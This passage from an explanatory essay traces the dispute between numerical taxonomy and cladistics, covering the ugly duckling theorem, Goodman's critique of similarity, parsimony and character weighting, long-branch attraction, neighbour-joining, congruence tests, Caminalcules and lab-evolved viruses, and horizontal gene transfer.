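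Cormack cites a finding that some distance formulas can put two areas with the same plant species, in different amounts, further apart than two areas with no species in common. For example, the Euclidean distance between a plot with 10 heathers and 10 ferns and a plot with 50 of each is 56.6. The distance between a plot with five heathers and no ferns and a plot with five ferns and no heathers is only 7.1. An ecologist interested in the total amount of vegetation might accept this, but one interested in which species live together would not.

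The school could reply that different clustering rules usually agree if the groups are distinct. Cormack's distinction between classifying and dissecting supports this. Two dense clusters of buildings with empty country between them are two villages. If the buildings run together, any boundary a surveyor draws dissects a single settlement. Agreement between rules is therefore good evidence that a gap exists in the table of distances.

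Agreement between clustering methods is not evidence that the distances are right. Single linkage and average linkage both join P to R if the lengths are in centimetres, and both join P to Q if they are in metres. Taxonomists had no agreed way to compare a millimetre of wing with a gram of body mass, as there is for comparing a metre north with a metre east when mapping villages. Cormack condemned the tendency to treat numerical taxonomy as "a satisfactory alternative to clear thinking", having seen the number of methods grow much faster than the reasons for choosing between them.

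### The ugly duckling theorem

If a taxonomist tried to avoid choosing characters by counting every feature an object could possibly have, every pair of different objects would be equally similar. Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s and named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling", since it makes an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson gives a careful version of the proof and examines ways to avoid its conclusion.

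Suppose there are *N* possible kinds of object, where objects of the same kind agree in every respect under consideration. A predicate, such as "is yellow", picks out the subset of kinds it is true of. If every subset counts as one predicate, including the empty subset and the full one, there are 2ᴺ predicates.

A predicate is true of two distinct kinds exactly when its subset contains both. Each of the other *N* − 2 kinds can be in the subset or out of it, so there are 2^(N−2) such subsets. This number is the same for every pair of kinds, which proves the theorem. The same reasoning shows that 2^(N−2) predicates are true of only the first kind, 2^(N−2) of only the second, and 2^(N−2) of neither. The simple matching coefficient is therefore 1/2 for every pair, and the Jaccard coefficient is 1/3.

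Two ducklings and a cygnet show how it works:

| Bird | Yellow | Spotted | Spotted if yellow, plain if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First duckling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second duckling | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cygnet | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the first two characters, the two ducklings match once, and the first duckling doesn't match the cygnet at all. On "yellow" and the strange third character, the first duckling matches the other duckling and the cygnet once each. Neither choice loses information, because any two characters are enough to work out the remaining one. On all three characters, every pair of birds matches exactly once.

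One could object that the third column isn't a real feature. Many philosophers agree and accept only a sparse set of properties, but Blumson shows that it is surprisingly hard to specify that set in purely logical terms. Leaving out predicates that nothing satisfies makes no difference, because every predicate that two existing objects share is satisfied by something. Keeping only the most specific predicates, one for each kind, means that no two kinds share any property, so the similarity between any two kinds is zero.

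David Armstrong's influential theory allows properties joined by "and", as long as something has both, but not properties joined by "or". Suppose an object is red and square, and that both are properties. "Red and square" is then a property as well. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", which joins two properties by "or", so the theory rules out "red" as a property. The same argument rules out "square". Blumson concludes that on this theory no object can have more than one property, which again makes every similarity between different objects zero.

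Blumson prefers to keep all the predicates and weight them by how natural or important they are. A sparse theory is the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0. Logic puts some limits on the weights. For example, "red and square" should count for at least as much as "red", and "red" for at least as much as "red or green". Beyond this, Blumson requires only that a combination be at least as unnatural as the sum of its parts, which leaves a great deal of freedom in setting the weights. If its unnaturalness had to equal that sum, "red or orange" could come out exactly as natural as "yellow or purple", although red and orange things look more alike.

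If there are no limits on how predicates are weighted, the weights can be chosen to produce any table of similarities. Suppose only predicates that are true of exactly two kinds get any weight. The shared weight of two kinds is then the weight of the one predicate that picks out that pair, which can be set to any value. Counting all predicates equally makes every pair equally similar.

### What Goodman's argument leaves standing

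The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the same count in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) as part of a wider attack on the idea of similarity. He argued that calling two things similar is almost uninformative unless we specify how they are similar. At an airport check-in, a spectator might compare bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner. Goodman also described three glasses, one holding water, one hydrochloric acid, and one water with red dye in it. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third because both contain water.

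Naming the respect in which two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman thought it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. If we say that two bags are similar in that both are going to Paris, we have only said that both are going to Paris. Counting important properties doesn't give us a fixed notion of similarity either, because importance changes with "every shift of context and interest".

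Numerical taxonomists did state the respects in which they compared organisms. Anyone could read the list of characters and check the calculation, so the statement that two bees matched on 80 of 100 listed characters was clear. Goodman's argument applies to the further step of calling this the bees' *overall* similarity, as though the result no longer depended on the list. The argument has little force against someone who states the characters and weights and explains what they are for.

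Some weighting is therefore unavoidable, whether a taxonomist sets the weights openly or sets them implicitly by choosing which characters to list. Some weightings are still better than others. The ugly duckling theorem shows that we cannot rank them by logic alone, so ranking them takes evidence, as does finding out how many legs a beetle has. If a museum gave each specimen's catalogue number a thousand times the weight of its anatomy, the resulting groups would help somebody find the right drawer but would be nearly useless for predicting whether an animal had a backbone.

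Goodman's remarks on prediction suggest a way to compare weightings. Any future event will resemble the past in some respect, just as any new point on a graph will lie on some curve through the old ones. Goodman suspected that people's successful habits of prediction might provide standards of similarity, rather than the reverse. A taxonomist could apply this idea by forming groups from half of the characters and checking how well they predict the other half. This would give a reason other than taste to reject weightings that predict badly. Michener's bees complicate the test, because groups that predict larval features well may predict adult features badly. The taxonomist still has to decide which features the groups should predict.

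## How cladistics groups by descent

Numerical taxonomists had to decide which features their groups should predict. Willi Hennig avoided that decision by using classification to show which organisms share the most recent ancestors. Lizards, crocodiles and birds branched from one another in one particular order, whatever a zoologist chooses to measure. But nobody can observe an ancestor that died more than 200 million years ago, so cladists had to infer the order from a table of characters, the same sort of evidence other taxonomists used.

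### Three reasons for a likeness

Crocodiles and lizards are both cold-blooded, crocodiles and sparrows both have a gizzard (a muscular part of the stomach that grinds food), and sparrows and mice are both warm-blooded. In Hennig's view, these similarities had different causes, and only the gizzard was evidence for a group.

Crocodiles and lizards inherited their cold blood from a distant ancestor they share with the sparrow. The sparrow's lineage later became warm-blooded, so the cold blood of crocodiles and lizards shows only that their lineages did not. Birds and mammals became warm-blooded separately, so their warm blood is a convergence. The gizzard arose in a common ancestor of crocodiles and birds, after the lizards' lineage had split off, and both inherited it. This makes it a shared derived character, which Hennig called a *synapomorphy*.

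Whether a character is derived depends on the group under study. Feathers are evidence that birds form a clade, but they can't show whether a sparrow is closer to a crow or to a duck. Traditional taxonomists complained that cladists were using only part of their data. In *The Compleat Cladist*, a student workbook, Wiley, Siegel-Causey and colleagues (1991) replied that cladists had already used the ancestral features, at the level where those features first appeared. Pineapples and mosses both have chlorophyll, and some mistletoes lack it. If this were evidence that pineapples are closer to mosses than to those mistletoes, it would also be evidence that pineapples are closer to green algae than to those mistletoes.

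### Outgroups and the shortest tree

A table of characters doesn't show which states are ancestral. To find out, cladists usually look at an *outgroup*, an organism outside the group under study. For a group made up of lizards, crocodiles and birds, frogs can serve as the outgroup, because they branched off before the other three separated from one another. Frogs are cold-blooded, so cold blood is probably the ancestral state in the group and warm blood the derived one.

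Characters often support conflicting groups. Cladists then use *parsimony*, which means choosing the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes.

The imaginary taxa A, B and C show how much difference this can make. A and B matched on six characters out of ten, which made them the closest pair on the simple matching coefficient. Now add an outgroup that scores 0 on every character. There are three possible trees, each joining a different pair first:

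| Characters | Taxa with state 1 | Changes if B and C join first | Changes if A and B join first | Changes if A and C join first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 and 8 | B and C | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Only characters 7 and 8 distinguish between the trees. If B and C are closest relatives, state 1 can arise once in their common ancestor and pass to both. If A and B are closest relatives, state 1 has to arise twice, or arise in the ancestor of all three and then disappear in A. The other eight characters need one change each on every tree, because in each only one taxon differs from the outgroup.

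Grouping by descent therefore reverses the similarity result. A and B looked alike because they both kept six features that C had lost or altered. Both also resemble the outgroup for the same reason. A matches the outgroup on nine of ten characters, so a numerical taxonomist who clustered all four taxa would have joined those two first.

On the shortest tree, C's lineage has changed eight times since the ancestor of all three taxa, B's three times and A's once. *Systematic Analysis of DNA Microarray Data* (Planet, DeSalle and colleagues, 2001), which applies taxonomists' methods to gene activity, points out that average linkage recovers the underlying branching only when lineages change at the same rate. If C had changed in only one of the first six characters, B and C would also have been the most similar pair.

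Three taxa have three possible trees, four have 15, and ten have more than 34 million. The anthropologist Matt Cartmill argued that parsimony was impractical because nobody could evaluate so many. Farris (1983), in *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis*, replied that scientists need a way to judge between competing hypotheses, but don't have to find the best one immediately. Farris, who did much to turn Hennig's ideas into algorithms, had also published a method for finding short trees without trying every possible tree.

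### Clades and other groups

A *monophyletic* group is a clade, such as B and C with their common ancestor. A *paraphyletic* group contains an ancestor but leaves out some of its descendants. The traditional reptiles are paraphyletic because they exclude birds. A group of A and B without C would also be paraphyletic, because C descends from their common ancestor too. A *polyphyletic* group contains organisms whose similarity evolved separately, and excludes their common ancestor. Warm-blooded animals are an example, since the last common ancestor of birds and mammals was cold-blooded.

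Grouping by shared ancestral characters tends to produce paraphyletic groups, and grouping by convergences produces polyphyletic ones. Members of a paraphyletic group may have little in common except that they lack a change that occurred in their relatives. Invertebrates, for example, are the animals that never evolved a backbone. They include the octopus and the starfish, although a starfish is more closely related to a person than to an octopus.

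Wiley and colleagues also give a biological reason for insisting on clades. Biologists know of several processes by which one species gives rise to another, but they know of none by which a whole genus or family gives rise to another. So "birds evolved from reptiles" can only mean that birds evolved from one species, which taxonomists have classified as a reptile.

### What a weight measures

For numerical taxonomists, no fact determined how much leg length should count towards overall similarity. Cladists also give some characters more weight than others, but their weights express how strongly each character supports a group. Farris notes that giving a character a weight of 3 has the same effect as finding three independent characters with the same distribution. When characters conflict, good weighting lets a cladist dismiss the weaker evidence. A character is reliable evidence of ancestry,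 and deserves a high weight, if it seldom evolves more than once or disappears. Whether it does is a fact about the organisms, even if nobody has discovered it yet.

In *Estimation of Conservatism of Characters by Constancy Within Biological Populations*, Farris (1966) defended the common view that characters that change slowly are the best guides to relationship. He treated low variation within a population as a sign that a character changes slowly.

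Farris (1969), in *A successive approximations approach to character weighting*, used the agreement between characters instead. Reliable characters mark out clades, and any two clades on a tree are either separate or nested, so reliable characters form a nested pattern that unreliable ones fit only by chance. *Week 3* (2016), lecture slides by the geneticist Joseph Felsenstein, describes a test for characters that don't fit this pattern, which the biologist E. O. Wilson published in 1965. For example, lizards have neither a gizzard nor warm blood, crocodiles have only the gizzard, mice have only the warm blood, and sparrows have both. Getting from one of these combinations to all four takes at least three changes, so at least one of the two characters must have changed more than once.

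Farris's method starts with the shortest tree under equal weights. The taxonomist counts how often each character changes on that tree, gives less weight to characters that change often, and finds the best tree under the new weights. The taxonomist repeats these steps until the tree stops changing.

The choice of starting tree can decide the result. In an example from Felsenstein's slides, the first two of four characters change once each on tree I and twice each on tree II, and the last two do the reverse. Each change gets a weight of 1/(n + 2), where *n* is the number of times that character changes.

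| | Total using weights from tree I | Total using weights from tree II |
|---|---|---|
| Tree I | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| Tree II | 1.83 | 1.67 |

The lower total is better, so a taxonomist who starts from either tree will stop there. The slides' remedy is to score each tree with the weights calculated from that tree. Both then score 1.67, so they correctly tie. Taxonomists call a widely used version of this *implied weighting*. *Weighted parsimony outperforms other methods of phylogenetic inference* reports that implied weighting beat equal weighting and model-based methods in simulations using models of change that the paper describes as realistic for anatomy. Simulations with other models had favoured competing methods.

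Felsenstein also derived weights from rates of change, in *Likelihood approach to character weighting and what it tells us about parsimony*, a report from 1981. Suppose a character has two states and switches between them at rate *r*. The probability that it has a different state after time *t* is

½(1 − e^(−2rt))

which is close to *rt* when *rt* is small. The probability that it has the same state is then close to 1. Apart from a constant, the probability of the observed characters on a given tree is roughly the product of *rt* for every change that the tree requires. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the most probable observations belong to the tree with the smallest total weight, where

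weight of a change = −ln(rt)

A change with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.00001 has a weight of 11.5. Two changes in the faster character therefore weigh less than one change in the slower. If every change were a hundred times less likely, the weights would be 9.2 and 16.1, and two changes in the faster character would weigh more. The ratio of the weights approaches one as changes become rarer, so equal weighting is the limiting case in which all change is extremely rare. Equal weighting is therefore a claim about evolution that could be false, although the numerical school had defended it by appealing to ignorance. Someone still has to estimate the rates of change, usually from a tree.

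### Circularity, ancestral states and convergence

The numerical school's charge of circular reasoning seems to apply to cladists too, because calling the gizzard a shared derived character assumes the common ancestor that the gizzard was supposed to be evidence for.

Hennig thought that a genealogy and its evidence could correct each other. To get started, he used what he called the auxiliary principle, which is to presume that organisms inherited a likeness from a common ancestor unless there is evidence against it. Other characters can show that this presumption is wrong. Wings alone might suggest that birds belong with beetles, but a bird's backbone, lungs and four limbs put it with crocodiles, so wings must have evolved at least twice. Wiley and colleagues point out that without the principle, a taxonomist could dismiss any inconvenient likeness as a probable convergence. The principle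 seems sound as long as there are many characters and they can change independently.

Mistakes about ancestral states are harder to rule out. If the outgroup had scored 1 on characters 1 to 6, the zeros shared by A and B would count as derived. The tree joining A and B would then need 12 changes, compared with 16 for the tree joining B and C and 18 for the one joining A and C. A zoologist who compared a lizard, a crocodile and a sparrow, using a mouse as the only outgroup, could make this kind of mistake by concluding that warm blood was ancestral and that cold blood united the crocodile with the lizard.

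Using a frog and a trout as outgroups would correct the error. Wiley and colleagues say that an analysis usually needs more than one outgroup. *On Outgroups* (1993) recommends analysing the outgroups together with the group under study, without deciding beforehand which character states are ancestral. The zoologist still has to know from other evidence that frogs and trout lie outside the group.

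Critics also said that parsimony assumes convergence is rare, because it chooses the tree with the least convergence. Farris compared choosing this tree to fitting a line through scattered points on a graph. The usual method minimizes the scatter around the line but doesn't assume that the scatter is small. If ten characters support one group and one character supports a rival, the frequency of convergence alone is no reason to prefer the rival. But Felsenstein (1978) showed that very unequal rates of change can lead parsimony to the wrong tree however many characters there are.

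A character that evolved more than once can still be evidence of descent. Farris and Kluge (1986), in *Synapomorphy, Parsimony, and Evidence*, argue that the best tree is the one that explains the most likenesses by inheritance. If warm blood evolved separately in birds and mammals, inheritance can't explain why a sparrow and a mouse share it, but it can still explain why a mouse and a whale do. Hennig therefore listed warm blood as a derived character of birds and, separately, of mammals. Some taxonomists preferred to discard any character that conflicted with the largest set of mutually consistent ones. Farris and Kluge objected that this treats every likeness in the discarded character as a convergence. Snakes and some amphibians lost their legs separately, but it would be absurd to conclude that each species of snake also lost its legs separately.

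### Mayr's case for keeping the reptiles

Ernst Mayr accepted cladistic methods for working out how lineages branched, but he objected to classifying by branching alone. This left out how far each lineage had diverged, which he considered some of the most important information about evolution. Since birds and crocodiles split, for example, birds have evolved feathers, flight and warm blood, while crocodiles have kept much more of their ancestral body plan. Mayr also objected to Hennig's use of the word "monophyletic". Evolutionary taxonomists had long applied it to any group whose members all descended from a common ancestor within the group, and the traditional reptiles met that test.

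According to *The Limits of Cladism* (1979), by the philosopher David Hull, cladists recorded only the branching because they could discover it with reasonable certainty and represent it fairly easily in a classification. A classification made on Mayr's principles is harder to read, because someone who sees reptiles and birds listed as separate classes can't tell whether they branched apart early or birds changed a great deal later.

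Mayr's system also had no unit for measuring divergence. Bats evolved flight and remained mammals, and snakes lost their legs and remained reptiles, but birds got a class of their own. A specialist might defend each decision, but another who weighed the changes differently could not show that it was wrong. Cladists can still record divergence by marking the changes on the branches of the tree, but they don't use those changes to decide what belongs to a group.

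Mayr had a point about usefulness, though. A student who knows only that crocodiles belong with lizards may wrongly expect them to have a three-chambered heart, while one who knows only that they belong with birds may wrongly expect warm blood. Planet and colleagues constructed an example with four cell samples and 25 genes in which similarity and parsimony gave different trees. Only the parsimony tree would group the cancerous samples together if certain genes caused the cancer, but the similarity tree would give a meaningful group if certain other genes did. Mayr's argument is strongest for people studying how animals live now and weakest for those studying their history. A palaeontologist who asks why the dinosaurs died out, for example, needs to know that one branch of them, the birds, survived.

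### Choices that remain

Cladists still have to divide organisms into characters. Suppose A and B also share a derived jaw shape. If a taxonomist scores it as one character, the tree joining B and C still requires fewer changes, 12 rather than 13. If another taxonomist scores three parts of the jaw separately, the tree joining A and B requires fewer, 15 rather than 16. The second taxonomist has made a mistake if all three parts changed in a single step. The table can't show whether they did, but studies of how jaws develop might.

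Taxonomists must also choose where to divide measurements into states. Leg lengths of 4, 6 and 9 mm become "short, short, long" if the line is at 7 mm and "short, long, long" if it is at 5 mm, so the choice determines which two animals share a state.

Changing how the characters are described can even remove all the evidence for a group. Suppose the taxa are insects, character 1 is spotted wings and character 7 is long legs. We can replace character 7 with "has exactly one of these two features", and combine characters 2 and 8 in the same way. The new table keeps all the information, because we can work out the old columns from it. But only B now has state 1 for the two new characters, and each of the three trees needs 10 changes.

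Parsimony is therefore coordinate dependent too. But cladists have a reason to reject the new characters, because a single event can alter two columns at once. When C's lineage gained its spots, for example, its scores for both "spotted wings" and "has exactly one of these two features" would have changed. A good character for cladistics can change independently of other characters as lineages descend, and biologists can investigate whether it does.

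Ranks are arbitrary in a less harmful way. Wiley and colleagues observe that birds are the same animals whether taxonomists call them a class, an order or a family. But a family of beetles and a family of birds need not have anything in common except the word "family", so counting families is a poor way to compare beetles with birds. The herpetologists de Queiroz and Gauthier, who wanted to reform how taxa are named, quoted the biologist J. H. Woodger's 1952 remark that evolution cannot be "grafted, so to speak, onto the Linnaean system".

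Taxonomists also choose which clades to name. If every fork in a tree of Michener's 98 bee species has two branches, the tree contains 97 clades with more than one species. The pattern of descent makes all 97 equally real, and taxonomists name the ones they expect to talk about.

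## What decided the dispute and what survived of the losing side

Cladists claimed that classifying by descent also gave better classifications in practice. From the late 1970s, both sides tried to test this.

### Do different characters give the same groups?

Michener had expected the larvae and adults of his bees to give very different classifications by similarity. In 1978, Mary Mickevich used that kind of disagreement to compare methods of classification. She chose organisms with two kinds of recorded characters, such as larval and adult features or anatomy and proteins, and classified them separately by each kind. A method did well if its two classifications agreed, which taxonomists call congruence. Rohlf, Colless and Hart (1983), in *Taxonomic Congruence*, count eight methods and nine data sets in the study. Mickevich concluded that cladistic classifications were more stable.

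Rohlf and Sokal questioned the design and methods in 1980. Mickevich changed some of the methods and published new results that year in a paper whose title mentioned "Rohlf and Sokal's misunderstanding". Donald Colless reworked the figures for the silversides, a genus of small fish, and then joined Rohlf and Hart in reanalysing the larger study. These critics could not confirm the advantage for cladistics.

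The same thing happened with the Leptopodomorpha, a group of bugs that includes the shore bugs. In 1980, Randall Schuh and John Polhemus compared classifications based on the bugs' anatomy, ecology and geography, and concluded in favour of cladistics. A year later, a single issue of *Systematic Zoology* carried a critical re-examination by Sokal and Rohlf and a defence by Schuh and Farris.

The dispute was hard to settle partly because taxonomists had no neutral way to measure how well two trees agree. One index counts the groups that appear in both trees and divides by the largest number possible, which is *t* − 2 for *t* species. Suppose the larvae of five species give a tree in which 1 and 2 join first, and then 3, 4 and 5 join one at a time. In the adult tree, species 1 has moved to the base, so 2 and 3 join first, then 4, then 5, and finally 1. The trees agree completely about the other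 four species, but they share no groups and score 0. Now suppose the larval tree instead pairs 1 with 2, and separately pairs 3 with 4 and then adds 5 to that second pair. Moving species 1 to the base of this tree leaves two of its three groups intact, so the score is 2/3. Different methods tend to produce trees of different shapes, so a difference in their scores may partly reflect shape.

A high score also doesn't prove that a classification is right. A taxonomist who always grouped animals alphabetically, without looking at their traits, would get perfect congruence.

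The two schools also had reason to interpret a low score differently. The larvae and adults of a species share one line of descent, so if the cladistic trees built from them conflict, at least one tree is wrong. Classifications by similarity can conflict without either being wrong, although the numerical school had promised a single stable classification.

### Invented animals with a known ancestry

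Nobody knew the true ancestry of the organisms in any of these studies, which Sokal (1983) called a major impediment in *A Phylogenetic Analysis of the Caminalcules. I. The Data Base*. Sokal could avoid this problem by using the Caminalcules, imaginary animals drawn by Joseph Camin, a colleague at Kansas. Camin made each new species by tracing an earlier one and deliberately altering some of its features, so it kept the rest unchanged. There were 29 living species and 48 fossil ones, spanning 19 time periods. Camin revealed the true tree to Sokal in 1970, but Sokal restricted access to it and did not study it closely until 1981.

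Sokal scored the living species on 85 characters and clustered them by similarity, using average linkage. They fell into five groups, which Sokal called genera, and these matched the main branches of the true tree that led to living species. But those branches had begun at very different times, so groups of equal rank could differ greatly in age.

The clustering was less independent of human judgement than it looks. Distances and correlations gave substantially different trees for the Caminalcules, and Sokal chose correlations as the standard partly because they came closer to the groups taxonomists had formed by eye. Small decisions about scoring also mattered. While preparing the study, Sokal corrected 13 of the 2,494 entries in an older table and rescored other characters. The old and new trees for the 29 species shared 24 of 27 possible groups when he used correlations (a congruence of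 0.89) and 22 when he used distances (0.81).

Because Sokal knew the real tree, he could also measure how untidy the animals' evolution had been. He divided the number of changes that had occurred by the fewest that could have produced the same range of states. For the imaginary taxa A, B and C, the minimum was 10 changes. If A and B had been closest relatives, there would have been at least 12, for a ratio of at least 1.2. On this and other measures, the Caminalcules resembled real organisms in a survey of 19 data sets. However, they represent only one made-up history, and Camin never wrote down the rules he followed in drawing them.

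Camin and Sokal had already noticed that when people tried to reconstruct the animals' ancestry, the trees closest to the truth needed the fewest changes. In 1965 they published one of the first computer parsimony methods, which searched for such trees. It assumed that a character could change from its ancestral state to a derived one but never back. Sokal, a founder of numerical taxonomy, had therefore helped to invent the rival approach, numerical cladistics, a year before Hennig's book appeared in English.

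### Viruses bred in the laboratory

In 1992, David Hillis and colleagues reported an experiment in which T7, a virus that infects bacteria, evolved along a known tree. According to a Macmillan biology textbook, the researchers split one culture in two and kept one half as the outgroup. They split the lineages in the other half every 400 generations until they had eight, and saved samples at each branching point. They also added a chemical that causes mutations, so the viruses would show about as much change and convergence as the organisms biologists usually study. Other investigators then analysed the final viruses without knowing their history.

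Eight lineages can have 135,135 different branching trees, and Hillis and colleagues identified the right one. They also inferred the features of the ancestral viruses with more than 98 per cent accuracy. This was good evidence that biologists can recover a history they did not see. But all five methods they tried gave the correct branching order, including average linkage, a method of the numerical school, so the result did not favour cladists over that school.

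The textbook prints 23 DNA positions from the viruses, labelled A to H. Clustering the eight by average linkage on these positions gives the true tree. If the outgroup joins the analysis, the same method makes a mistake:

| Comparison | Average number of differences |
|---|---|
| F and H with the outgroup | 6.5 |
| F and H with B and G | 7.5 |

Average linkage joins F and H to the outgroup, although their closest relatives are B and G. All four share derived states at two positions, which is enough for parsimony to group them correctly. B and G then changed at four more positions, where F and H kept the ancestral states and so still resemble the outgroup. The positions were chosen for a textbook exercise, so they can't show how often this happens, but they do show that overall similarity and shared derived states can support different groupings in real DNA.

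James Bull, one of the T7 team, and his colleagues later grew separate lines of another virus, phiX174, on two species of bacteria. After 11 days, 42 per cent of the mutations had appeared in more than one line. The lines had evolved so many of the same changes that no method could recover their known history from the final DNA.

### Which tree gives the shortest description?

Farris tried to beat the numerical school by its own standard. Sokal and Sneath, following Gilmour, had called a classification more natural if people could make more statements about its groups. In papers from 1977 onwards, Farris argued that cladistic trees met this standard better because they summarised the characters most efficiently.

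For example, a handbook covering taxa A, B and C might begin by stating that every animal in the group scores 0 on all ten characters unless otherwise noted. If it groups B with C, it needs two statements to record that both have state 1 for characters 7 and 8, six more about C, one about A and one about B, for a total of ten. If it groups A with B, as the similarity calculation did, it must list characters 7 and 8 separately for B and C, which raises the total to twelve. The number of statements equals the number of evolutionary changes on the tree, so the tree with the fewest changes always gives the shortest handbook.

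A numerical taxonomist could reply that A and B match on six characters and B and C on only three, so more statements are true of the first pair. Which pair has more in common depends on whether a statement that already holds for the whole group should be counted again. All six matches between A and B are shared zeros, which are already listed on the handbook's first page. Farris's way of counting seems better for anyone who wants to learn something new from being told an animal's group.

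However, the argument proves less than cladists needed, because it connects a short description to the tree with the fewest changes, which may not be the true tree. If A and B really were closest relatives, a classification by descent would need the longer handbook. Someone who valued only brevity would then have a reason to reject the true clade.

### More data and a worse answer

In 1978, Felsenstein showed that the tree with the fewest changes can be the wrong one even with unlimited data. Suppose K and L are closest relatives, and so are M and N. The lineages leading to K and M change quickly, so a two-state character has a 40 per cent chance of ending each in a different state from the one it started in. The chance is only 10 per cent for the lineages leading to L and N, and for the branch connecting the two pairs.

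Parsimony uses only the characters that divide the four species into two pairs. Out of 1,000 characters, an average of 68 will correctly pair K with L and M with N, but 124 will pair K with M and L with N, and 52 will pair K with N and L with M. K and M often match because each has changed independently, while a character can support the true pairs only if it changes on at least one of the three slow stretches. A biologist might get the right tree by luck with ten characters, but would almost certainly get the wrong one with ten thousand.

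If *p* is the probability of change on the two fast lineages and *q* the probability on the other three, parsimony goes wrong in this way whenever

p² > q(1 − q)

Here p² is 0.16 and q(1 − q) is 0.09. Farris, who defended parsimony against this argument, thought that a result about a model of evolution has little force unless real organisms evolve that way. That is a fair reply to the claim that parsimony usually fails, but it doesn't help a biologist who has good reason to think that two of the lineages under study changed much faster than the others.

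Simple similarity fails on the same example, because L and N have both changed little and still look alike. But the raw proportion of differences underestimates how much evolution has happened, since a character that changes twice returns to where it began. If *D* is the proportion of characters on which two species differ, the amount of change between them under this model is

d = −½ ln(1 − 2D)

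| Pair | Proportion that differ, *D* | Corrected distance, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| K and L, or M and N | 0.420 | 0.92 |
| L and N | 0.244 | 0.33 |
| K and M | 0.484 | 1.72 |
| K and N, or L and M | 0.436 | 1.03 |

L and N are still the closest pair, so average linkage would join them first. Neighbour-joining, a method that Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei published in 1987, avoids this mistake by allowing for the fact that some species are far from everything. For *n* species, it first joins the pair with the lowest value of

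Q(i, j) = (n − 2)d(i, j) − rᵢ − rⱼ

where rᵢ is the sum of the distances from species *i* to all the others. This is −4.11 for K and L and for M and N, and −3.89 for every other pair. So neighbour-joining recovers the true tree from nothing but a table of distances, in a case where parsimony would fail. It depends on the correction being right, and a biologist who misjudged how the characters change could still get the wrong tree.

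### Similarity as evidence

Farris held that shared derived characters are the only available evidence about genealogy, unless somebody watches the descent happen. The example of K, L, M and N suggests this is too strong. A table of distances doesn't show which characters are derived, but it can still be enough to work out who is related to whom.

Gregory Mayer (not Ernst Mayr) explained in *Re*, a 1993 message to an academic mailing list, how someone with cladistic aims could use a similarity method. Mayer argued that phylogenetics is an intention rather than a technique. Average linkage is a method of estimating history when somebody uses it for that purpose, and a good one if DNA changes at a constant rate. Mayer compared this to using the middle value of a sample to estimate the mean, which works if the distribution is symmetrical. Sneath and Sokal had used the same calculations without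 this intention, and their 1973 book explicitly separated overall similarity from the branching of lineages.

The long dispute mainly brought out the difference between defining a natural group by overall similarity and using similarity as evidence for one. The definition failed because taxonomists could change the similarity by changing their tables of traits, and nothing outside the tables showed which one was right. Biologists still use similarity as evidence to estimate descent, because those estimates can be wrong and biologists can investigate when the method will fail and how to correct it. No test had shown that cladistic methods were always more stable or more accurate, but cladists had a better account of what a classification was supposed to get right, and that seems to have mattered more.

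Similarity has also kept some of its old role in Sneath's own field. Bacteriologists commonly assign two strains to the same species if the DNA their genomes share is at least about 95 per cent identical. Gower had objected that adding shared characters raises every similarity figure. This rule is less vulnerable to that objection than older fixed levels of similarity, because researchers comparing whole genomes don't choose which characters to include. The exact figure is still a convention, which microbiologists chose to match an older laboratory test.

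### What the schools shared

Sterner and Lidgard reject the usual story of a war that cladistics won. They think historians, including David Hull, have paid too much attention to the quarrels of a few leading theorists and too little to what most taxonomists did. In practice, the schools borrowed a great deal from each other. For example, Camin and Sokal developed a parsimony method, and Farris's algorithms used the same kind of table that Sokal and Sneath had made standard.

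Sterner also finds a less visible influence. Sokal and Sneath separated the study of methods from the study of particular organisms, so that one person could specialise in improving classification and another in beetles. That division of labour and the habit of treating an organism's features as statistical data both lasted after most biologists had given up the school's idea of a natural group.

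Some cladists think that too much of phenetics survived. Mooi, Williams and Gill (2011), in *Numerical cladistics, an unintentional refuge for phenetics*, complain that parsimony programs sometimes group organisms by ancestral features, which Hennig had ruled out. In one of their examples, with six taxa and eight characters, all four of the shortest trees group the same two taxa together. The only states that distinguish this pair from the other four taxa are zeros, the state at the root of the tree. Two distance methods, average linkage and neighbour-joining, also produce this pair.

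A defender of the programs would say that the zeros may be reversals, characters that changed to 1 and then back to 0 in the pair's common ancestor. Mooi and colleagues ask what such a character has reverted to, since 0 may cover many different conditions. This is a good objection to a badly defined character but a less convincing one to reversals in general. Snakes descend from animals with legs and lost them in a change their relatives did not share, even though a table might give a snake and a trout the same 0 for "legs". Biologists need other characters to tell lost legs from legs that never evolved.

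Another group of cladists wanted to keep Hennig's methods without his evolutionary assumptions. Norman Platnick, Colin Patterson and other *pattern cladists* argued, mainly in the late 1970s and 1980s, that taxonomists should first discover how characters form groups within groups, a pattern that evolution could then explain. They thought a pattern found by assuming evolution would be poor evidence for any theory of how evolution worked. They did not deny common descent, although creationists circulated a recording of a talk by Patterson as if he had.

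Pattern cladists shared the numerical school's wish to classify before explaining, but they looked for nested characters rather than overall similarity. Their position has few supporters today. One problem is that characters can conflict. A cladist who accepts common descent can say that at least one of two conflicting characters must have changed more than once. Without that assumption, it is harder to justify treating the conflict as an error to be resolved rather than as two patterns in the same animals.

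### Genes that cross between branches

Descent also has limits as a standard. TalkOrigins' *Introduction to Phylogenetics* says that common ancestry predicts a single historical tree for species that mainly inherit their genes from their parents. But bacteria often acquire genes from bacteria other than their parents, sometimes from distant relatives. According to a Macmillan textbook, the genes for drug tolerance and for nitrogen fixation (turning nitrogen from the air into a usable form) are known to move between branches. Biologists have recognised about 50 major groups of bacteria but still disagree about the order in which the groups branched.

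If only a few genes moved in this way, biologists could treat them as exceptions and build the tree from the rest. Doolittle (1999) argued that the problem may be much larger, because most bacterial genomes contain genes from several sources. If so, better methods would not find a single true tree of life, because the history of life was not shaped like a tree.

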